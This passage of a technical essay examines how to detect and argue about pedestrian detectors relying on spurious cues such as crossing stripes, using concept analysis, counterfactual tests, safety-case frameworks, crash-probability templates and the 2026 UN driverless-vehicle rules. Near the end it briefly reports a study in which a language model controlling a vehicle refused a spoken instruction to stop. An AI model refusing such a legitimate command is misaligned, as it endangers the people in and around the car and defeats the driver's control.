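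Neither rule would reveal the dependence on stripes while the stripes are there, because at a crossing the head and the output agree, whatever made the output high. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) uses the term "concept validity" for the requirement that an evaluation measure the safety concern it is meant to address, so "concept" here means the concern, not something inside the network. Evidence about body parts has little concept validity for a claim about crossing markings, because the result could be the same whether or not the detector also used the markings.

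### When the leg depends on the road

The monitor also needs linear concept models that recognise a head or a leg equally well on every kind of street. In their 2025 study, Schwalbe and colleagues tested whether such models depend on the background, using more than 50 concepts in seven kinds of network. They cut objects out of photographs and placed them in front of real scenes, generated scenes, and patchworks of eight patches, each from a different scene. The concept models frequently depended on the background, and some performed worse on road scenes. The team gives the example of wild animals, which photographs usually show among vegetation. A concept model for an animal might do well in a test but fail when the animal is crossing a road.

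Such a bias in the concept model can come from the photographs that define the concept or from the detector under study. The team distinguishes the two by retraining the concept model on randomised backgrounds. For example, the original "leg" model might find 80% of legs beside stripes but only 50% elsewhere. If the retrained model finds 78% beside stripes and 76% elsewhere, the bias came from the original photographs. If it finds 78% and 55%, the detector probably represents legs less clearly where there are no stripes.

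The second result would be a serious warning, because the stripes would already be affecting the detector's representation of a leg before later layers combine body parts into a person. The check needed only one round of new backgrounds and one late layer to produce useful results, but it does not cover the whole network. In networks with several branches, which are common in object detectors, the team examined one representative branch. A carmaker would want to examine the others too, since they may handle pedestrians of different sizes.

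The carmaker should take the same care with the concept "crossing". If the example photographs show people on the crossings, the concept's vector will point partly towards people, and TCAV will wrongly indicate that a detector uses the stripes when it ignores them. Kim and colleagues found similar mixing when they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to the concept "CEO" and the top three were pinstripes. The carmaker should therefore define the concept with photographs of empty crossings and contrast these with empty asphalt instead of random pictures.

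### Attribution maps

An attribution map gives every pixel a value for its contribution to an output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how much the pedestrian score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter or darker. SmoothGrad averages such maps over several noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a neutral image, often a black one, to the real one. A heat map of these values might highlight the stripes around a pedestrian's feet, but it would not show why they matter, which might only be that they improve contrast. The map also cannot highlight missing stripes when their absence causes the detector to miss someone on an unmarked street.

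Kim and colleagues compared attribution maps with TCAV using pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, some with a caption printed in the image. They trained four networks on captions of varying reliability, then tested them on pictures without captions to see which had relied on the words. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, even the one whose training captions were always right, so a perfect correlation in the training data need not lead to reliance. For cucumbers, the balance between picture and caption changed with the reliability of the captions. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty people used attribution maps to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more, and they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

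The test without captions, which the researchers used as ground truth, is itself a kind of counterfactual test. If the carmaker can convincingly remove the stripes from a scene, testing the model on the edited scene shows directly whether it relies on them, while TCAV provides only indirect evidence. TCAV is more useful for concepts that are hard to edit, or for choosing which edits to make.

### Cues that the user does not know

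The snow in the husky-and-wolf experiment was an easy cue to find. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when users do not know which cue to look for. They planted a cue in the training images of one class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. The images were hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs.

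To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They called a model "spurious" if more than 85% of its answers changed to the class associated with the cue, and "normal" if fewer than 10% did so for every cue. They examined both kinds of model with four types of attribution map, TCAV, and a method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction.

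The similarity score for the maps is 1 when two maps are identical and usually well below 0.1 for two random images. The figures below are for the hospital tag in hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Similarity across the four map types | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious model's map of an image with the tag, against an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 to 0.81 | The maps find a known, visible cue |
| Normal model's map of an image with the tag, against the same ideal map | 0.46 to 0.61 | The maps also highlight a tag that the model ignores |
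| Maps from both models for images without the tag | 0.35 to 0.75 | Images without the cue give the user little warning |

In the last row, three of the four methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity by the paper's rule of thumb. The maps differed between the two models, but an engineer normally has only one model and so cannot see that difference.

TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts by name, and it produced fewer false alarms than the maps. It did not reliably detect reliance on the blurred background, even when they tested that concept by name. When they tested only ordinary concepts, TCAV gave similar results for the spurious and normal models.

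The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants had heard beforehand about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median answers.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
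|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model. Without a warning, maps and TCAV made people somewhat warier of the spurious model than of the normal one, so "ineffective" is slightly too strong for these medians. Still, a median of 3 would not stop a carmaker from releasing a detector. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm that a model relies on a visible cue if the user already suspects that cue, examines images that contain it, and explains the output it favours. In the town, this means explaining the pedestrian score for scenes at a crossing, even though the accidents would happen elsewhere.

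*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) has a more hopeful subtitle, which states that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. The paper also compares explanations from models with and without the fault. A carmaker could make this comparison by training a second detector on data in which markings are equally common with and without pedestrians. It would need to train several of each detector, because random seeds alone can also make detectors differ. Adebayo and colleagues tested only classifiers, and their spurious models almost always followed the planted cue. A detector that uses stripes only for faint figures at dusk would probably be harder to catch.

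### Naming concepts with a vision-language model

If concept analysis works best with a named cue, the carmaker could use a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to suggest cues. Engineers would find directions inside the detector that strongly affect the pedestrian score, collect the images that activate each direction most, and ask the model what those images have in common. They would then add a label such as "street lamp" to the list of cues to test. Adebayo and colleagues did not examine this approach, so their results for users without a warning do not show how well it would work.

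A plausible label can easily be wrong. Suppose 46 of the 50 images that most strongly activate a direction show crossing stripes, and the vision-language model labels the direction "pedestrian crossing". In the carmaker's original data, 92% of pedestrians are at a crossing, so we would expect the same 46 images out of 50 if the direction represented only the human figure. The engineers can test the label with photographs of empty crossings and of people on bare asphalt. If the direction responds to the people and not to the empty crossings, the label was wrong.

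The opposite error is more dangerous. The vision-language model might label a direction "pedestrian" when the direction responds to stripes, because people are the most obvious thing in the pictures. The engineers would then see no reason to investigate, so they should run the same check on directions with harmless labels, at least the most influential ones. The check may still miss background blur and other cues without a simple name. The carmaker can measure how many it misses by planting cues in trial detectors, as with a search based on generated images.

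### Models built to expose their features

Developers can also build a network whose intermediate results have a fixed meaning, instead of analysing a finished one. For example, a pedestrian detector might first estimate whether a head, a torso and legs are present, and then decide from these estimates alone whether there is a person. The last step receives no estimate for stripes, so stripes appear unable to affect the decision.

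Crossing stripes can still influence the final decision if the concept estimates depend on them. For example, the estimate for "leg" might be 0.4 for a half-hidden person on bare asphalt and 0.7 for the same person at a crossing. The last step would then respond to the crossing through the "leg" estimate. Schwalbe and colleagues note in their 2025 study that developers of such models must take special care to avoid this leakage of other information. The design still helps with testing, because the carmaker can run a counterfactual test that removes the stripes and measures how much each estimate changes, even in scenes where the final decision stays the same.

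### Separating content from style on a runway

A more ambitious design aims to keep everything irrelevant out of the numbers the decision depends on. In his ETH Zurich master's thesis, *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2022) develops this design for estimating an aircraft's sideways offset and angle on a runway from an onboard camera. He calls these two quantities "content" and everything else, such as the time of day and the choice of runway, "style".

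An encoder turns each image into separate content and style numbers, a decoder approximately rebuilds the image from both, and the final prediction uses only the content numbers. Developers train the model on pairs of images that share one content variable but otherwise differ, such as images with the same offset on two different runways. Averaging the corresponding number across the pair forces it to represent what the two images share. Valentin argues that the model is "very unlikely" to rely on spurious correlations if the content numbers capture the content correctly and contain nothing else.

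The argument depends on five assumptions, which fit the runway better than the town.

| Assumption | On the runway | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| A small set of content and style variables describes each image | Plausible for offset, angle and the main surroundings | Hard to satisfy for a busy street |
| Content variables are numerical and independent of each other | Offset says nothing about angle | A person's position and walking direction are related |
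| Content is independent of style | Time of day says nothing about offset | A crossing makes a pedestrian more likely |
| Training covers the full range of content, with a known distribution | Offsets within 10 metres and angles within 15 degrees | Possible for distance, harder for posture |
| Each image has one correct answer, apart from some uncertainty | Two adjacent runways would violate this | Two pedestrians would violate this |

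The third assumption nearly rules out the problem from the start. If style carries no information about content, no style variable can predict the right answer, so the data contain no spurious cue of that kind. The carmaker could make its training data satisfy the assumption by balancing the markings, but only for cues it has already identified.

Valentin proposes a test of the separation. Engineers try to predict a style variable, such as the time of day, from the model's internal numbers with a linear model. For each content number, they divide its coefficient by the standard error:

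T = coefficient / standard error

The model passes if no content number has a significant coefficient. The test has to use balanced data, because in the carmaker's original images even a perfect "pedestrian" number would help to predict stripes. A model is also more likely to pass when the sample is small. A coefficient of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.015 gives T = 1.3 and passes, while the same coefficient from 100 times as many images would have a standard error of about 0.0015, which gives T = 13 and fails. It would be better to require the whole confidence interval to lie within a limit set beforehand.

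With two content numbers and 20 style variables, there are 40 tests. At the 5% significance level, two of them would fail on average even if the separation were perfect. A linear test also does not detect effects that cancel out.

Valentin cites a 2019 proof that a model cannot, in general, discover such separate variables without supervision. He also cites a 2020 method based on image pairs, which another team successfully used on images from a real camera in 2021. He states that he has no empirical evidence yet for his own proposed model, either on its accuracy or on his tests. His framework therefore sets out what a developer would have to demonstrate for a task with two numbers to predict, which is considerably easier than a street with an unknown number of pedestrians.

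### Roles in the safety case

In a safety case, concept and attribution analyses can be used to find cues to test, to corroborate other evidence, or to support a claim directly.

| Method | Suitable role | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | Finding cues | The images contain the cue, and a counterfactual test follows |
| Naming by a vision-language model | Finding cues | Engineers check the label on new images |
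| TCAV for a named cue | Corroborating a counterfactual test | The example photographs contain no pedestrians |
| Body-part rules | Corroborating evidence of correct detection; monitoring | The concept models work on all kinds of street |
| Models with separated features | Direct support for a limit on reliance on named cues | Developers show the separation in the finished detector, under changes to each cue |

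A positive finding is stronger evidence than a negative one. If TCAV shows that crossing markings strongly raise the pedestrian score at dusk, the carmaker has a defeater for the claim of no reliance and must investigate, even if every counterfactual test so far has passed. If TCAV shows no such effect, the engineers can record in the safety case which layers, concepts and scenes they examined, but they cannot conclude that the detector ignores the markings.

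## Whether the evidence can be sufficient

Data checks, road tests, counterfactual tests and concept analyses can each miss a detector's reliance on a spurious cue. A carmaker therefore has to combine them in one argument and decide how strong a claim that argument can support.

### One argument for the town detector

The carmaker could aim for claim D, that any remaining reliance on spurious cues causes no unacceptable risk on the town's streets. It could organise the evidence into the four categories that Burton (2022) proposes in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*. Direct measurement records how often the system fails. Evaluation of insufficiencies looks for specific weaknesses in the model, through targeted tests or by inspecting its internals. Operation-time measures catch errors while the car is driving. Design-time measures, such as better training data or a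 narrower ODD, make errors less likely.

| Sub-claim | Main evidence | Burton's category | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training data give the detector little reason to use a named cue | Counts of each cue beside pedestrians and beside other objects; safety analysis of the dataset | Design-time measures | Training started from an older network that already relied on the cue |
| Changing a named cue loses fewer than 1 in 1,000 detections, at dusk as well as by day | Counterfactual tests, with concept analysis as corroboration | Evaluation of insufficiencies | The image editor left a faint ghost of the stripes |
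| The detector rarely misses a person throughout the car's approach, on marked or unmarked streets | Held-out tests and randomly selected road recordings | Direct measurement | The town has removed crossings since the recordings |
| Radar, tracking and the driver keep most of the remaining misses from ending in a collision | Tests of the whole car, including deliberately suppressed detections | Operation-time measures | A parked car hides the person from camera and radar alike |

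The carmaker also has to state its assumptions. The labels must record people and markings correctly, the edits must change only the cue, future traffic must resemble the recordings, and the radar must not fail in all the same encounters as the camera.

If the carmaker could measure missed pedestrians perfectly, it could support claim D without evidence about training data or named cues. It needs that evidence because its recordings contain few difficult scenes and cover only past traffic. Burton similarly argues that nobody can fully describe how likely each input is in road traffic, so a measured failure rate only approximates the real one.

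He expresses the whole inference as a formula, which in words reads roughly as follows:

(every measured property meets its target) and (operation-time measures catch the required share of each kind of error) ⇒ind (the failure rate is acceptable)

The letters "ind" mark the step as inductive, so the conclusion can be false even if everything before the arrow is true. Burton calls this step a "leap of faith" and wants the evidence to make it as small as possible. He thinks that no single category of evidence will typically be sufficient.

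Burton's example analysis of a pedestrian detector lists spurious correlations in the training data only as a cause of false positives. This is too narrow for the town, where missing stripes cause false negatives. The omission matters because, as Burton notes, there may be no effective way to counter false negatives during operation, which increases the demands on the design.

### Two explanations for the same data

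This argument cannot establish Claim A, that no spurious cue affects any detection. The list of possible cues is open-ended and could include kerbs, lamps, shadows, a smear on the lens, the colour of the evening sky and any combination of these. Counterfactual tests and concept analyses examine only cues that someone has listed or discovered, and formal verification covers only changes that a formula describes. Road tests can include the effects of unlisted cues, but only in the conditions that occurred during the tests.

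*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that a learning algorithm cannot determine from pooled data alone which features are reliable. Its numerical example fits the town if the detector has just two yes-or-no features, a human outline and crossing stripes. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the label in 10,000 patches from two districts.

| | Stripes agree with the label | Stripes disagree |
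|---|---|---|
| **Outline agrees with the label** | 6,375 | 1,125 |
| **Outline disagrees** | 2,125 | 375 |

The outline is right for 75% of the patches and the stripes for 85%. The outline might be right 75% of the time in both districts, with the stripes right 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Or the stripes might be right 85% of the time in both districts, with the outline right 70% of the time in one and 80% in the other. Both explanations produce the same table, so only a record of which district each patch came from could show which feature is stable.

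The general theorem assumes that a causal process generated the data, that the reliable features are the direct causes of the label, and that the algorithm is given only inputs and labels from a mixture of environments. Lin and colleagues illustrated it with handwritten digits coloured red or green. An algorithm that inferred the environments reached 67.2% accuracy on new data when the digit's shape was the stable feature, but 17.8% when colour was. A method that was given the true environments reached 66.4% and 84.7% respectively.

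Engineers know that a pedestrian is a person and not a patch of paint, and these algorithms lack that information. Engineers can therefore tell that stripes are a spurious cue, but this knowledge does not help with a cue that nobody has thought of. The theorem also concerns learning from collected data. A counterfactual test adds information by changing the scene, so the theorem does not limit what such a test can establish about a named cue.

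Recording the district is not enough if the districts are too alike. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified setting in which relations are linear, noise is normally distributed, and environments differ only in how the spurious features depend on the label. If that dependence is the same in every environment, no amount of data can identify the reliable features. If it varies, the amount of data needed falls with the square of the variation, so six times the variation would reduce it by a factor of 36.

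In one of their simulations, more variation between environments raised the share of correctly selected features from 20% to 100%. The 20% was no better than chance, since four of the 20 features were reliable. Zhou and colleagues give a condition that guarantees identification, but it requires at least one more environment than there are independent spurious directions, for example 21 environments for 20 directions. Fewer environments can be enough if the spurious features vary in a simpler way.

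These numbers do not carry over to the town because an object detector is not linear. The practical advice probably still applies, so filming in two very different neighbourhoods may reveal more than filming in ten similar town centres. Zhou and colleagues also argue that finding the reliable features could take an impractical amount of computation even when there is enough data, but this result depends on an unproven assumption about how hard a related search problem is.

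### From missed frames to a crash

Claim C is easier to support because it concerns a finite list of cues and allows some lost detections. With enough valid pairs of scenes, the carmaker can show that the rate of lost detections is probably below the limit. To support claim D, the carmaker must also connect the detector's errors to collisions.

Salay and colleagues provide a template for that connection. It starts with a driving scenario in which a wrong action by the car would cause a crash. Engineers then work out the "misperception pattern", the sequences of detection errors that would lead the car to take that action. The probability of such a crash is

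P(scenario) × P(pattern, given the scenario) × P(crash, given both)

In the worked case, a car travelling at up to 40 km/h approaches a stopped car, and a detector processes ten laser scans a second. In the worst case, interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, leads to a collision. A tracker, which retains objects between frames, loses the stopped car only after nine consecutive misses. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames, out of at most 55 during the approach.

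| Scene | Upper bound on share of scenes | Upper bound on missed frames | Upper bound on 14 or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than ten objects within 40 metres | 4.3% | 11.0% | 0.00206 |
| All others | 97.3% | 6.7% | 0.0000115 |

Together, the two rows give a bound of about 0.0001 on the probability of a crash per approach, nearly nine-tenths of it from the crowded scenes. Salay and colleagues assume that the car meets a stopped car every 500 metres, or every 45 seconds at full speed, so the bound works out to one crash in about 125 hours of driving. That would be unacceptable in a product, although the assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. The calculation does show how a car whose detector misses one frame in 15 can complete nearly every approach safely.

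A carmaker could apply the template to the town by treating "half-hidden person on an unmarked street at dusk" as a separate condition, as Salay and colleagues do for crowded scenes. A cue that nobody had named would have no separate condition, so the average for all other scenes would hide its effect.

The template also reserves part of the risk for scenarios that the hazard analysis missed. Salay and colleagues suggest estimating this part from a catalogue of situations that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. This assumes that automated cars crash in the same kinds of situations as human drivers, which is doubtful when the cars make errors that people do not.

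### When the miss persists

The low probability in the worked case depends on missed frames being independent of each other, but a miss caused by absent stripes tends to last for the whole approach.

Suppose, at the opposite extreme, that the detector either found a stopped car in every frame of an approach or missed it in every frame. The same rates of missed frames would then allow a dangerous pattern in about 7% of approaches instead of 0.01%, and the bound would be one crash every 11 minutes. Even if only 1 approach in 1,000 had a persistent miss, the pattern would be ten times as likely as the calculated bound allows. Salay and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They expect a detector that misses an unusual car once to keep missing it, and they propose a separate formula for such cases.

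The tracker also helps less with persistent misses. It can fill a gap in the detections of an object that the detector has already reported, but it cannot track someone the detector has never reported. A person who steps out from between two parked cars may be such a case.

The argument that tracking absorbs misses is therefore sound for brief, scattered errors but weak for errors driven by a cue. The carmaker could account for both by counting whole approaches that contain a dangerous pattern of misses, instead of calculating their number from single frames. Supporting a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent approaches without such a pattern, and covering rare conditions separately would take many more.

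### Other sensors and a narrower domain

A second sensor can detect people the camera keeps missing if it does not share the camera's weakness. In the invented fault tree for the town, the camera missed 60 of 200 half-hidden people at dusk throughout the approach. Suppose a separate radar model misses 20 of the 200. If the two fail independently, the radar should detect about 54 of the 60 people the camera missed, leaving about 6 undetected. If the camera also missed all 20 people the radar misses, the radar detects only 40 of the 60, leaving 20 undetected.

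How much the failures overlap depends on the cue. Radar barely registers paint, so a radar model is unlikely to have learned to use crossing stripes. But if the carmaker recorded all its sensors on the same drives through the town centre, where pedestrians seldom stood near parked cars, both models might treat a row of parked cars as evidence against a pedestrian. Testing each sensor's model separately would not show how often both fail together.

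Radar can make up for the camera missing a pedestrian only if the car is allowed to brake on a radar detection alone. In SMIRK, the camera model has to confirm that the object the radar detects is a pedestrian, so adding the camera reduces ghost braking but cannot reduce missed pedestrians.

Restricting the ODD can remove the condition in which a cue fails. A driverless taxi could avoid unmarked streets at dusk, or drive more slowly there. Braking at 8 m/s², a car stops in about 12 metres from 50 km/h but in just over 4 metres from 30 km/h, not counting the distance it covers before the brakes act. If the detector first detects a person at 10 metres, the slower car can probably stop in time.

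The same measure does little for the emergency braking function in the town, because people would still drive on unmarked streets without its help. For such a function, the carmaker has to improve the detector or add a sensor.

### Evidence that fails together

If a counterfactual test and a concept analysis use the same list of cues, both will miss any spurious cue that isn't on it. In that case, their agreement in finding nothing is weaker evidence than it looks.

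As an example with invented figures, suppose a detector relies on a dangerous cue that has a 70% chance of being on the carmaker's list. Each method finds a listed cue 90% of the time and never finds an unlisted one, but a careful review of road failures has a 60% chance of finding the cue whether or not it is listed.

| Evidence | Chance that the cue escapes notice |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual test alone | 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 37% |
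| Counterfactual test and concept analysis, wrongly treated as independent | 0.37 × 0.37 = 14% |
| Counterfactual test and concept analysis with the same list | 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 31% |
| Counterfactual test and review of road failures | 0.37 × 0.4 = 15% |

Adding more methods that use the list could never bring the chance below 30%. The review of road failures lowers the chance more than the concept analysis does, although it is worse at finding listed cues.

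Pieces of evidence can share other weaknesses. If one team labels both the training data and the test data, the same pedestrians may be missing from both. If one image editor produced all the counterfactual pairs, a flaw in it could affect every result. A GSN diagram does not show these shared weaknesses, because two solutions under the same goal look like separate supports. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) describes the meaning of GSN diagrams as still largely informal, including how to combine several supports and account for their dependence. A carmaker could at least record, beside each claim, which lists, images, labels, tools and people its pieces of evidence have in common.

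### Defeaters and residual doubt

Safety engineers can look for such weaknesses systematically with Assurance 2.0, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby that makes defeaters an explicit part of the argument. Its manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), treats the step from evidence to claim as a human judgement that someone must document. In one example, a critic challenges seemingly strong evidence for a test oracle (the means of deciding whether a program's output is correct) by asking whether that evidence concerns an earlier version of the system. The carmaker faces the same objection whenever it retrains its detector and keeps the old test results.

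The manifesto generally recommends rating the strength of evidence as low, medium or high instead of assigning a number. An ordinary held-out test would rate low as evidence against reliance on stripes. A counterfactual test on difficult scenes could rate high as evidence against reliance on stripes but still low as evidence against reliance on spurious cues in general.

For each defeater, the carmaker can show that it is false, change the system or the claim, or accept it openly as a residual doubt. Staged photographs might refute the suspicion that the image editor left faint traces of the stripes. No test can refute the defeater "the detector relies on a cue that nobody has listed". The carmaker can only limit the harm such a cue could do, mainly with road measurements and other sensors, and explain why the remaining doubt is tolerable.

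Assurance 2.0 aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*). This seems out of reach for claim A, because it is always credible that another cue will be discovered. Claim D is more resilient, because such a discovery need not overturn it if the measured miss rate already includes the harm from that cue and traffic has not changed.

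Chen and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, apply Assurance 2.0 to whole vehicles. They replace the broad claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe with the claim that it meets all its requirements. They justify this replacement with a "side claim" that the requirements are complete and correct. They then divide the argument into three phases (requirements engineering, verification and validation, and the period after deployment) and each phase into its usual stages. They examine each stage under six headings borrowed from manufacturing: people, machines, materials, methods, measurement and environment.

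This scheme makes it harder to forget a whole area of work, such as incident handling or the quality of test data. Chen and colleagues describe the six headings as exhaustive, but exhaustive headings do not produce a complete list of cues. Datasets belong under "materials", and an engineer could fill in that heading without considering dropped kerbs. The argument therefore depends heavily on the side claim that the requirements are complete, and an unlisted cue is a defeater for that claim.

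ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for judgement. It has one clause on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, another on evaluating the assurance argument, and an informative annex with an example argument. Because ISO offers principles instead of detailed requirements, the carmaker has to justify its own limits, such as 1 in 1,000 lost detections, and explain why meeting them is enough. Its clause on measures during operation covers periodic re-evaluation of the argument, so a verdict of "sufficient" is provisional.

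### Who decides that the evidence is enough

The carmaker's engineers judge the argument first, but they have an interest in finishing it and tend to overlook what it omits. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) summarises the review criteria in the GSN standard. Reviewers check whether they can follow the argument, whether it contains structural faults such as circular reasoning or unsupported claims, and whether it is complete and unambiguous. Last, they look for defeaters and judge whether the argument is sufficient overall. A safety case that ignored dropped kerbs could pass all the earlier checks.

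Besides reading the argument, an independent assessor could write a separate list of cues before seeing the carmaker's and choose some of them for new counterfactual tests. The assessor could also use the overlap between the two lists to estimate how many cues are on neither, as the SMIRK team did for faults in its document review. The estimate would be too low if some cues are hard for everyone to think of.

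On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum in Geneva adopted the first global regulations for fully automated vehicles. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system and must demonstrate safety through simulation, track tests and road trials. Virtual test tools must meet credibility criteria, which would be relevant to a carmaker that relied on simulated scenes with and without stripes. After deployment, manufacturers must monitor and report the driving system's performance.

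They must also give structured evidence that the system poses "no unreasonable risk", as Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports. This standard is much closer to claim D than to claim A. It leaves the manufacturer and the authority to decide what counts as unreasonable, and for whom.

The comparison with a human driver raises the same question. Suppose a competent driver fails to brake in time for 1 in 1,000 ordinary pedestrians and 2 in 100 half-hidden ones on unmarked streets, while an automated car fails for 1 in 10,000 of the ordinary pedestrians and 4 in 100 of the half-hidden ones. Among 10,000 pedestrians, 200 of them half hidden, the driver would fail about 14 times and the automated car about 9 times. An authority that looked only at the average would approve the automated car, even though it is twice as dangerous as the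 driver for the people its detector tends to miss.

The rules do not apply in the same way everywhere. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum added identical rules to two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle produced in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China adopted the rules through the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. China is also preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). A carmaker may therefore have to convince several authorities with the same safety case.

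Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM expected them to enter into force about a month after adoption. In the AFP report carried by The Korea Herald, the secretary of the responsible UN working party said he expected January 2027. The rules do not cover assisted driving, so they would not apply to the town's emergency braking function, which supports a human driver.

### Models without a separate perception output

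The argument for the town depends on engineers being able to see the detector's output. An end-to-end model turns sensor data directly into a planned path or driving commands, and may not produce a list of pedestrians. If it doesn't, the carmaker has no detections to count, so "fewer than 1 in 1,000 lost detections" has no meaning.

A test could count changes in driving instead, but some of those changes are desirable. If removing a crossing's stripes from an empty street makes the car drive slightly faster, the model may have learned to be careful at crossings. A requirement that stripes must not affect the output would forbid this caution. A better requirement is that the car stops in time for any visible person in its path, with or without stripes. Testing this requires simulating the whole approach, because each action changes what the cameras record next.

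With the template by Salay and colleagues, engineers can still estimate how often a scenario occurs and how often the car crashes in it, but they cannot do the middle step, which is to calculate the probability of a misperception pattern from missed frames. They have to measure dangerous driving directly, and because it is much rarer than a missed frame, this takes far more testing.

Looking inside the model does not easily replace the missing output. Valentin argues that it is generally hard or impossible to verify whether a network has captured known mechanisms in the data unless it has intermediate variables with a defined meaning. Engineers could train an additional output that marks pedestrians, but the planned path might still depend on the stripes.

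Standards also offer limited support. Chen and colleagues consider it difficult to justify an end-to-end system by standards alone, because the technology lacks validated standards and guidance. Their framework can organise the argument for such a system, but it does not supply the missing tests for reliance on a cue.

The carmaker loses still more evidence if it builds on a general-purpose model from another company. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) examines large language models that turn spoken commands into vehicle controls. A carmaker that uses such a model does not control its training or its training data, so it cannot balance the data or trace them to safety requirements. In Burton's terms, the carmaker loses many of its design-time measures and has to rely more on testing, monitoring and restrictions on use.

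Feakins and colleagues tested four models with 30 spoken commands. One model refused an instruction to stop, and some took many seconds to answer. The team built a GSN argument around these hazards and marked parts as incomplete because the existing solutions did not support the claims. A carmaker that cannot yet measure how much its end-to-end model relies on crossing markings could likewise mark that part of its safety argument as incomplete, and keep the model off public roads until it has the evidence.
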